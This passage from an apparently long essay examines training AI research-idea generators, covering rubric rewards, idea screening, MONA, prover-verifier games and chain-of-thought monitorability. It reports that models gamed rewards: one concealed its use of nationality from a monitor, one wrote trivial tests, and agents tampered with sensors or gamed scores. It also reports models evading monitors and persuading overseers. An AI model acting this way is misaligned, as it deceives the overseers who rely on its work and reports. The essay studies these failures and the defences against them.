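- Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that when every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO gives no learning signal. They therefore selected 20 problems near the edge of the model's ability in each round and had a teacher model write out solutions. After three rounds of this followed by reinforcement, pass@256 was 9.8 points above the starting model on average. Ordinary reinforcement changed it by −0.5.

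Cai and colleagues present their result as a way past the base model's limits, but it also supports Yue and colleagues' finding that a model can learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger teacher. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) similarly proposes that earlier training supplies missing skills, which reinforcement learning then combines and strengthens.

For research ideas, the evidence suggests that outcome training will make unconventional approaches more common if the ideator already proposes them occasionally, but will seldom find those it never proposes. Before spending money on experiments, a developer can check for this problem by sampling a few thousand ideas from the model before and after expert training. If expert training has nearly eliminated some kind of idea, the developer can add examples of it, much as Anthropic's researchers assigned starting directions to their agents. *When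 RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes another option, applying the penalty only where the starting model rarely succeeds. In tests on mathematics, this preserved rare correct solutions that ordinary GRPO lost.

### Rubrics and checklists

The expert stage can also use a rubric, which is a list of requirements for a good proposal. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read published papers and write a research goal and ten requirements for each paper. The ideator saw only the goal and wrote a plan. A frozen copy of the untrained ideator, which could also see the requirements, graded the plan. A requirement counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan was also free of seven general faults, such as vagueness and unnecessary cost. A plan that met seven of the ten requirements earned 0.7, and a plan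 longer than 750 words lost a full point.

In a blind test, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans for 100 goals, though nobody ran the plans. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and rated the average usefulness of its plans at 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 before training. They also judged 84% of the rubric items necessary for a good plan. But the trained model's plans won only 36% of the comparisons on feasibility and 44% on how clear they were to implement.

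Over-optimization appeared here too. After about 120 training steps, the grader's scores kept rising but began to diverge from those of a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, and the later plans contained more unnecessary detail. Penalizing drift from the starting model isn't always worthwhile, however. In tests with a smaller ideator, removing the penalty raised the share of requirements met from 23.3% to 29.7%, as judged by Claude 4 Sonnet.

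A rubric written from a finished paper contains some information about outcomes, because the researchers usually knew by then what had worked. It also favours their own solution. When the goal was to improve the documentation that language models use for software tools, one rubric item required a trial-and-error method that imitates how people learn to use tools. A plan that used a different, better method would lose a tenth of the reward.

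*EvoIdeator* (2026) uses a fixed checklist of nine items, so its priorities are easier to inspect. Five are primary: grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a specific problem, attention to risks, and a sound method. Innovation is one of four secondary items, alongside writing, layout and length. If an idea meets at least four primary items, the reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, the reward is the number it meets out of all nine.

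Taken literally, the published formula gives 7 to an idea that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones, but only 5 to a perfect idea. It also gives no credit for innovation once an idea is sound.

The trained model in *EvoIdeator* has 4 billion parameters and revises each idea after reading written criticism. A language-model judge rated 47% of its revised ideas innovative, compared with 41% for the untrained model and 60% for the much larger Gemini 3 Flash. The trained model beat Gemini on four of the five primary items. No researchers rated the ideas, and the paper acknowledges that its reward sometimes neglects innovation.

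Developers could keep the experts' list of requirements but use experimental outcomes to set the weight of each one. If benchmark results show that innovation matters more than the experts thought, its weight goes up. In Goldberg's study of clinical psychologists, weights fitted to the diagnoses gave more accurate predictions than weights fitted to the clinicians' ratings. Fitting nine or ten weights would also take far fewer experiments than training a judge from scratch, but it can't add a requirement that the experts left off the list.

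### Screening ideas before running them

A judge can also reduce the number of experiments by rejecting ideas before anyone tests them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 ideas are good, and the judge passes 60% of the good ones and 20% of the others. It passes 30 good ideas and 190 bad ones, so the developer runs 220 experiments instead of 1,000. Testing 220 randomly chosen ideas would find only about 11 good ones. However, the judge also rejects 20 good ideas, which are never tested.

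*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes FOREAGENT, an agent that writes programs for machine-learning competitions and screens them before running them. At each improvement step, the agent writes ten candidate programs. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, reads a report on the data and compares the candidates in pairs, with a confidence threshold of 0.7. The agent then runs only the top candidate.

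DeepSeek's predictions were fairly weak. It picked the better of two programs 61.5% of the time and the best of five 31.1% of the time, compared with 50% and 20% for guessing. But a prediction takes seconds, while a run can take hours. With the predictions as a screen, the agent explored 3.2 times as many candidates, converged about six times as fast, and raised the share of human competitors it beat by 6% on average. These figures come from only five tasks, with three runs on each.

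Zheng and colleagues also found that, of two programs, the one that scored higher on validation data also did better on the final test only 72.2% of the time, so a prediction can still be useful after a run. If the prediction and the validation run make independent errors, the validation result is right about 81% of the time when the prediction agrees with it and 62% when it doesn't. A developer could repeat only the runs that contradict the prediction.

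Screening proposals helps only if the judge tends to prefer those that produce good results. Reviewers initially rated LLM-written proposals above human ones, but the LLM's lost that lead when Si and colleagues had researchers carry out the proposals. A screen based on the initial ratings would have favoured the LLM's ideas, probably without getting better results.

### Running some of the rejected ideas

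The 20 good ideas the judge rejected may not be a random sample of the 50. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 ideas are unconventional, and the judge rejects nine out of ten of them whether they are good or not. The following numbers give the same totals as before.

| | Unconventional ideas | Conventional ideas |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100, of which 10 good (10%) | 900, of which 40 good (4.4%) |
| Passed by the judge | 10, of which 1 good (10%) | 210, of which 29 good (13.8%) |
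| Rejected by the judge | 90, of which 9 good (10%) | 690, of which 11 good (1.6%) |

The developer sees only the middle row, in which unconventional ideas succeed slightly less often than conventional ones. In the whole pool, unconventional ideas succeed more than twice as often as conventional ones. A judge retrained on the 220 results the developer sees would keep its bias, even though every label is a measured outcome.

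Running some of the rejected ideas fixes this. The simplest method is to run a random 5% of them, or 39 of the 780, and count each result 20 times when retraining the judge. On average, the data then represent the whole pool. But the 39 would include only four or five unconventional ideas and about one good idea, so the judge would learn slowly.

A developer who suspects a particular bias can learn faster by testing it directly. Running 40 of the 90 rejected unconventional ideas would find about four good ones. If those ideas were as poor as the rejected conventional ones, four or more successes would occur less than 1% of the time. Running 40 ideas that the judge approved would have found between five and six good ones, so the test finds one or two fewer at first. But the developer learns that the other 50 rejected unconventional ideas are much more likely to be good than the 690 rejected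 conventional ones, and gets examples that could teach the judge to tell good unconventional ideas from bad ones.

These runs can still support a judge's mistaken bias if the experiments err in the same direction. If a coding model implements unfamiliar methods badly, they will look as poor as the judge predicted. The same will happen if an idea that works only at scale is tested on a small model. Before lowering its estimate of a whole class of ideas, a research group should inspect the code from a few failed runs and try at least one of the ideas on a larger model.

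## Understanding and overseeing directions chosen by outcome-trained systems

People still have to decide which of a system's proposals to fund, usually before any results exist. How well they can judge a proposal at that point depends partly on how the system was trained. A system rewarded for expert approval has to propose ideas that experts can recognize as good, but one rewarded for experimental results doesn't. Both its mistakes and some of its best proposals may therefore look wrong to an expert.

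The standard example is Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in a 2016 match of the board game Go. Top players took the move for a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that Go has a perfectly specified reward, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. Research benchmarks are less reliable, so a baffling idea that raises a score may be a discovery or may exploit a flaw in the benchmark, and a reviewer may be unable to tell which.

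Suppose an outcome-trained system produces 100 ideas that raise a score for reasons nobody understands. Thirty are real improvements and 70 exploit a flaw in the scoring. If reviewers can't tell them apart and approve half of each kind, they approve 15 real improvements and 35 ideas that exploit the flaw. Real improvements then make up 30% of the approved ideas, the same share as before the review.

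### Supervising the process instead of the outcome

Developers could instead reward a system for steps that people approve of, not for the final result. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for this in 2022 at Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant. They contrast outcome-based systems, which developers optimize end to end for good final results, with process-based systems, which break a task into steps that people understand and can supervise directly. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work before they had seen it do so, because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them.

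Stuhlmüller and Byun give two main reasons for supervising the process. First, outcome-based systems will be least useful in long-range forecasting, policy and theoretical research, where there are few outcomes to train on. Second, these systems will eventually learn to game their outcome measures, whereas a system that never trains on such a measure has no incentive to game it.

Ought's post concedes that end-to-end training almost always does better on any single metric. Computer vision and language processing both started with more structured systems and abandoned them for this reason. One reader objected that people running a process-based system would face strong pressure to optimize it for outcomes anyway. Another suggested spending the limited supply of human supervision on specifying outcomes better rather than on designing complicated processes. That seems sensible where results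 arrive within hours, as in much of machine learning, but it helps less with a two-year research programme, whose results are hard to specify and slow to arrive.

Stuhlmüller and Byun also describe a mixture of the two approaches for business decisions, which would suit research too. The system imitates choices that look good to people in advance, and uses predicted long-term results only to decide between options that look about equally good. An outcome-trained judge could break ties this way among proposals that experts already accept, but it could not select a good idea that experts reject.

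### How MONA separates approval from results

Grading each step doesn't prevent gaming if the training algorithm also passes the final reward back to earlier steps. The system then learns steps that the grader rates highly and that also raise the final reward, even if the grader wouldn't endorse how they raise it. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) to remove this incentive.

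In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation $s$ learns to choose the action $a$ that maximizes

$$r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \geq 1} \gamma^k r_k\Big]$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, $r_k$ is the reward $k$ steps later, and $\gamma$ is a discount for delay. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval:

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The optimization is therefore short-sighted, and any planning ahead has to come from the overseer.

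For example, a research agent might choose a benchmark and then develop a method for it. With ordinary reinforcement learning, an easy benchmark brings more reward later, so the agent learns to choose one. With MONA, the reward for choosing a benchmark depends only on how the overseer rates that choice at the time.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a language model that reviewed invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. The team built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most $0.7 - 0.3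 = 0.4$ points.

The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above 0.4, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. When the team changed only the nationality in the applications, the model did much worse, so its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score. Both models received the same rewards for each step. The only difference was that ordinary training also used the reward for the decision to train the rewriting.

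In another experiment, closer to the benchmark example, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write the same trivial test ten times. With MONA, the model earned less reward during training but wrote programs that did better on hidden tests.

This protection works only if approval doesn't depend on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model later made, nationality influenced the decisions again. A judge trained to predict benchmark winners could cause a similar problem if a developer used it as the overseer. It might approve an idea because similar ideas have scored well, even if they scored well by exploiting a flaw in the benchmark.

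An overseer that ignores outcomes is also hard to build. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studied a small grid world from the original MONA work, in which an agent can earn extra reward by tampering with a sensor. In the original results, ordinary reinforcement learning produced tampering 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. MONA with a perfect overseer produced no tampering and the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with simple trained models. The best of these also produced no tampering, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. This was a short pilot of mostly single runs, and an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to tamper.

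### What approval gives up

MONA rules out some good ideas for the same reason it rules out bad ones. In the following invented example, an agent chooses between a familiar research step and an unfamiliar one.

| Step | Immediate reward | Later reward the expert expects | Later reward if tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar | 0 | 1 | 5 |

MONA gives the familiar step 3 points and the unfamiliar step 1, so the agent learns to take the familiar one. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives them 3 and 5, so the agent learns to take the unfamiliar one. MONA therefore misses a real advance if the 5 reflects one, but avoids a mistake if the 5 comes from benchmark questions that leaked into the training data. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would have made a move like Move 37 difficult or impossible to learn.

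Critics of approval-based training can therefore argue that it brings back the human ceiling. Farquhar and colleagues have a partial answer. Suppose the overseer's approval equals the later reward that an expert would obtain by taking over after the current step. The agent then chooses the best next step on the assumption that the expert will finish the project, and does the same again at every later step. A standard theorem in reinforcement learning guarantees that its expected total reward is at least as high as the expert's:

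$$V_{\text{MONA}}(s) \geq V_{\text{expert}}(s)$$

An agent that only imitated the expert would match the expert's performance. But the theorem assumes that the overseer correctly predicts how well the expert would do after each possible step. A researcher who overrates elegant methods would pass that bias to the agent through their approval.

Rewarding approval also gives a system an incentive to be persuasive. Farquhar and colleagues show that a MONA agent can still gain by influencing the overseer's opinion of the current step. They note that letting the agent argue for its action first can make this gaming more likely. Even without such training, experts can overrate proposals, as they did with the language-model proposals that researchers later carried out. A persuasive argument can't change a measured score in the same way.

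Which reward is better depends on how much people can trust the measure. Anyone can check how fast a program runs, so requiring expert approval for programs meant to run fast would mostly exclude good ideas. A model's score on an automated safety audit is easier to raise without making the model safer, so an expert's doubts should carry more weight there. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought people could still detect and correct most of the gaming.

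### Training models to give checkable answers

A developer could keep the outcome reward and also train the system to produce answers that people can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They first trained a GPT-4-family model only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

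The team then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The team told the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a sneaky prover earned it for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. After each round, the team trained a new verifier on solutions that included those from earlier provers. They aimed for a verifier that would accept the helpful prover's correct solutions and reject the sneaky prover's incorrect ones.

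By the end of training, the helpful prover solved many more problems than the original model, and people could check its solutions just as well. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The method worked with a verifier built with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power but became unstable with a ten-thousandth. The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder for people to spot, though that finding comes from a pilot with design flaws.

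Developers could try the same game on research ideas that someone has already tested. A helpful model would argue for the idea that did better in the experiment, a sneaky model would argue for the one that did worse, and a small verifier would learn which arguments to trust. Research arguments would probably be harder to verify than solutions to school mathematics problems. A mathematical solution contains nearly everything a reader needs to check it, but the case for a research idea depends on facts that may be unknown until someone runs the experiment.

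Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish a legible solution from an explanation of how the model reached it. A person can verify a clear proof even if the model found the answer in some other way. The conclusion of a research proposal is hard to verify in advance, so a reviewer has more reason to ask what the model based its choice on.

### How far written reasoning can be trusted in 2026

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Training on outcomes has already made this reasoning less useful in some research systems, including Si and colleagues' ideator and the small judge trained on leaderboards.

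The earlier evidence on general-purpose models was more encouraging. According to Gizmodo, researchers including several from OpenAI argued in a 2025 paper that reading chains of thought was a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. OpenAI also found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, which it took as a good sign for monitoring.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models in the documentation for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's for most output lengths. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of how well a model can control its own chain of thought, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

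OpenAI concluded that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, based largely on tests that instructed the model to try. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and found it less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. Less readable reasoning didn't coincide with worse behaviour in OpenAI's tests, but it does make such behaviour harder to detect.

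Astra uses looped Transformers, which reuse the same layers several times so that a model can do more computation without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Kokotajlo, the forecaster who argued that AI research taste could far exceed the human range, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

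These findings are about detecting misbehaviour and don't measure whether a person can follow why a model prefers one research direction to another. They are still relevant to research taste, because a model with more control over its written reasoning can more easily give a rationale that had little to do with its choice. The rationale is then weaker evidence of why the model chose as it did.

Reviewers can test a stated reason by changing the facts it refers to, much as Farquhar and colleagues changed the applicants' nationality. If a model's stated reason for preferring a proposal is its low cost, a reviewer can triple the budget in the text and ask again. If the model still prefers it by the same margin, cost probably had little to do with the choice.

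### Checks that don't depend on the rationale

A reviewer who can't follow a system's reasons can still record its forecasts before the experiments and count how often they come true. Suppose a system gives each of 50 proposals a 70% chance of beating the existing method. If those forecasts are accurate and the results are independent, about 35 proposals should succeed, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50 \times 0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 3.2$. If only 25 succeeded, the system would clearly be overconfident.

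A system can have high overall accuracy because it does well on proposals that everyone agrees about. The reviewers should therefore record their own forecasts and look at the cases where they disagree with the system, which matter most. If the system and the reviewers pick different winners in 40 comparisons and the system is right in 28, someone guessing at random would do that well less than 1% of the time. The reviewers would then have a reason to trust the system's unfamiliar choices on similar questions, but the result would be much weaker evidence about its choice of a two-year programme.

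An ablation, which removes one part of a method and runs it again, can show which parts produce a result. If a method scores just as well without the new training objective that was supposed to improve it, that explanation is wrong even if the improvement is real. Wen and colleagues report that the agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, which found some methods the researchers called alien, usually ran extensive ablations themselves. This removed most of the parts that did nothing, and the methods stopped getting more complicated even while their scores kept rising. Simpler methods are easier to inspect and repeat, but an ablation doesn't explain why the remaining parts work.

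Replication by another group can catch lucky runs and coding errors. It may also catch a flawed measure, depending on what the second group changes. The table shows invented pass rates for two kinds of replication, applied to the same 30 real improvements and 70 flawed ideas.

| Check | Real improvements that pass | Flawed ideas that pass | Real share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who can't tell them apart | 15 | 35 | 30% |
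| Replication on the same benchmark | 27 | 63 | 30% |
| Replication on a new benchmark without the flaw | 27 | 7 | 79% |

Repeating the work on the same benchmark confirms that the scores are real but not that the ideas are good. A new benchmark helps only if it doesn't share the old one's flaw, so someone who had no part in building the old benchmark should choose the new one.

Rules for the research process can also limit gaming, but they can restrict discovery. Heath notes that an overseer who rewards statistically significant results recreates the pressure that leads to false discoveries, while one who only checks compliance with a preregistered plan may be too restrictive to allow any discoveries. A research group could require the system to register its forecast and its test of success, but let it change the method. After a change, the group would need to treat the next test as new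 and require a new forecast.

### Who chooses the questions

Every check so far requires someone to have chosen a question and a way to measure success. Wen and colleagues expect human effort in alignment research to shift from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing these evaluations. This leaves people with control, because they can set a goal without understanding every method that might reach it. But designing a good evaluation requires foreseeing how a score can mislead, and Wen and colleagues didn't foresee the ways their own agents gamed the scores.

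People may also let AI systems help choose research questions. In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, the philosopher Donal Khosrowi distinguishes systems that carry out tasks from systems that help set the agenda. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, a goal that people chose. Newer systems predict which topics will grow or recommend what to study next. More than 100 research group leaders from Germany's Max Planck Society rated how interesting they found 4,400 ideas generated by one of these systems, SciMuse. They gave nearly a quarter of the ideas 4 or 5 out of 5, and the developers then trained models to predict such ratings.

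Khosrowi asks four questions about agenda-setting systems:

- Can they guide research successfully, and how would anyone know?
- By which standards and values do they make recommendations, and are those the right ones?
- Can they lead to genuinely new discoveries?
- How can they take account of the social, moral and political values that shape research?

The predictions of outcome-trained systems can influence what they predict, an effect called performativity, which makes it hard to know whether the systems succeed. Suppose a system predicts rapid growth in one of two equally promising fields. If funders move money there in response, the field will produce more papers and citations, and the prediction will look accurate. A good record of forecasting topics or citations may therefore partly reflect the system's own influence. Forecasts of experimental results are less vulnerable to this effect,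 since announcing a forecast doesn't normally change the result. But if the system also chooses which experiments to run, nobody learns what the experiments it didn't choose would have found.

A funder could limit this problem by reserving some money for questions that researchers choose without seeing the system's recommendations. If the funder also randomly assigned some projects to one route or the other, it could compare the two routes' results more fairly. Someone would still have to choose the standard of success for that comparison.

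Some disagreements about research priorities would remain even if a system's forecasts were perfect. For example, the system might correctly predict that a given budget will produce more progress on a common, mild disease than on a rare, fatal one. Deciding which to study would still depend on how much weight people give to the patients with each disease.
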